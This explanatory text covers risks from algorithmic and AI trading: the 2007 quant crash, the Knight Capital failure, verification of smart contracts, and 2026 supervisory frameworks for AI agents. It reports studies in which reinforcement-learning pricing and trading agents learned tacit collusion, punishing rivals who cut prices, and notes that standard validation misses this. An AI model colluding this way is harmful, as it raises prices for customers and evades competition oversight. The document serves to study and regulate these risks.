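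In August 2007, before machine learning was common, several funds that traded shares by computer lost heavily within days, although the market as a whole moved little. Khandani and Lo concluded in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more large funds had probably sold in a hurry, which lowered the value of similar portfolios and made their owners sell too. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider models that share data, assumptions or methods, but a bank can do this only for its own models.

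### Algorithms that learn to collude

Learned programs can also adapt to one another. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers whose prices were set by *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run profit it expects from setting price *a* in situation *s*. It usually picks the price with the highest entry and sometimes tries a random one. After each round it updates the entry it used:

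*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α(π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)).

Here π is the profit the program has just made, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the prices *a*′ available there. The learning rate α controls how fast the table changes, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight of future profit. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored only each seller's last price, which gave 225 possible situations.

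With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopoly would have charged about 1.92. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. After a very large number of rounds, their behaviour stabilised, with average profits 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. The matching cut made the first one unprofitable in nearly all cases, which is also how human cartels discourage cheating.

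Dou, Goldstein and Ji found similar results for trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulated market, several Q-learning programs know more about an asset's value than other traders do. A simplified case shows why the programs gain if they all buy less. Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by $1. Two competing traders would each buy about 3,300 shares and make about $11,100. If each bought only 2,500, each would make $12,500, but the price would rise only halfway to the asset's true value instead of two thirds of the way.

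The programs learned such restraint in two ways. When there was little random trading, they used price movements to detect and punish a rival that traded too heavily, much as the sellers did. When there was a lot, large orders sometimes made heavy losses by chance, and the programs stopped placing them. All the programs shared this learning bias, so they all traded cautiously and made profits above the competitive level without any threat of punishment. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, and nothing in this second case resembles one.

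These are simulations of simple programs, and the outcome depends on their design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. But there is some evidence from real markets, where Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

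Ordinary validation could easily miss this behaviour. A validator who tests one program against a rival with fixed prices will see it learn the price that earns the most against that rival, as it should. The high prices appear only when two learning programs compete, and the second belongs to another firm.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-known failure of automated trading, at Knight Capital, involved no machine learning. Knight was one of the largest traders of American shares. Its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2012 programmers replaced that function with new code and reused the switch that had once turned the old function on. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what followed in its October 2013 order against the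 company.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | Technicians install the new code in stages but miss one of eight servers, and nobody checks their work |
| 1 August, from about 8:01 | An internal system sends staff 97 emails that mention an error in the router, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and incoming orders turn on the old function on the eighth server |
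| 9:30 to about 10:15 | The router sends millions of orders for 212 customer orders and makes 4 million trades in 154 stocks |
| During those 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the other seven servers, which makes those servers run the old function too |
| Afterwards | Knight holds unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and loses more than $460 million |

The old function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005, programmers had moved the code that counted completed trades and never retested the function, so it kept sending orders.

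Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. The account in which the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within a second. Engineers could have read every line of the program, but they failed to predict what it would do on a server they had forgotten. An enforced position limit would have stopped the orders almost at once, whatever the cause.

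### What trading firms must now do

An American rule already in force at the time requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, with a fine of $12 million.

European rules that have applied since 2018 are more detailed. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it to trade. When the algorithm first goes live, the firm must limit its orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses. *Pre-trade controls* block orders that are too large or too far from the current price. The firm also needs a *kill function*, which cancels all its outstanding orders at once. Staff must receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. Every year the firm must review its systems and test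 whether they can handle twice the peak message traffic of the last six months.

This is runtime assurance with very simple monitors, so it works equally well for a learned algorithm. But a kill function cancels only orders that have not yet traded, so a firm in Knight's position would still own the shares it had already bought. Firm-level limits also do little to stop the twenty funds from selling together, since each fund's sale may be well within its own limits.

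### Proofs about exchanges and smart contracts

Some financial programs are well suited to formal proof. One is the *matching engine*, the program an exchange uses to pair buyers and sellers. Its inputs are prices, quantities and times, and its rules are short: nobody pays more than they offered, better prices trade first, and earlier orders trade first among those at the same price. Researchers have written matching programs with machine-checked proofs that the programs follow such rules for every possible list of orders.

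Proof tools can also find errors in a trading venue's rules. In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, Passmore and Ignatovich (2017) analysed the published rules of a private trading venue run by UBS and found that order A could rank ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No program could put those three orders in a queue that obeyed the rules.

*Smart contracts* are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital money. They are short, often impossible to change after release, and attractive to thieves, so proving that they work correctly can be worth the effort. Suppose a contract lets people swap token A for token B and starts with 100 A and 10,000 B. The product of the two quantities must never fall below a million. Engineers can prove that no sequence of swaps breaks this rule.

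The proof does not cover what other programs do with the contract's prices. At the start, one A is worth 100 B. If someone pays in 10,000 B and takes out 50 A, the product is still a million, but the contract's price for one A rises to 400 B. A lending program that relies on this price would lend four times as much against each A. Someone who already owned many A tokens could borrow against them and never repay.

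In October 2022 a trader drove up the price of a token on the lending platform Mango Markets and borrowed about $110 million against his gains. A proof that the platform's code followed its specification would not have prevented this, because the designers would have needed a world model that included traders who manipulate prices.

### Agents that trade and pay

AI agents that can move money combine these problems. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, expected agents to make purchases for consumers and to devise and carry out trading strategies. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports her view that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person check every action is probably unrealistic. For example, if an agent makes 10,000 payments a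 day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes 83 hours, a full day's work for about ten people.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners on 4 November. It covers generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The OCC (2026) grades a system more by the possible consequences of its actions than by its sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors used to assign systems to four risk tiers, including whether an action is reversible and how much autonomy the system has. Giving an agent new permissions can therefore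 move it into a higher tier, even if the model stays the same.

According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the controls suggested in the OCC's framework include limits on how fast an agent can act, restricted permissions and a way to suspend it. Examiners may also ask whether a human reviewer has the information, authority and time to reject an action, since a person who only clicks "approve" adds little protection. The framework is not binding, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

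Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, plans a framework for AI agents too. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the framework would cover an agent's identity, the authority its user delegates to it, how it carries out transactions and who is accountable for them. The FCA also wants firms to report serious AI failures and near misses. In its latest survey with the Bank of England, 86 per cent of firms used AI in some form. An earlier survey found that 75 per cent used AI, but only 11 per cent used it for algorithmic trading, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*.

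Most of these measures apply to one firm at a time, but some of the risks arise between firms. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and leave fewer willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later in November the committee examined what could happen when many agents react to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

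Supervisors could study this by running several firms' agents together in one simulated market, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji did with their own programs. Firms would have to hand over agents they regard as trade secrets, and supervisors would have to repeat the simulation whenever a firm changed its agent. The result would also depend on how realistically the simulation represented everyone else in the market, including people who had noticed the agents and changed their behaviour.
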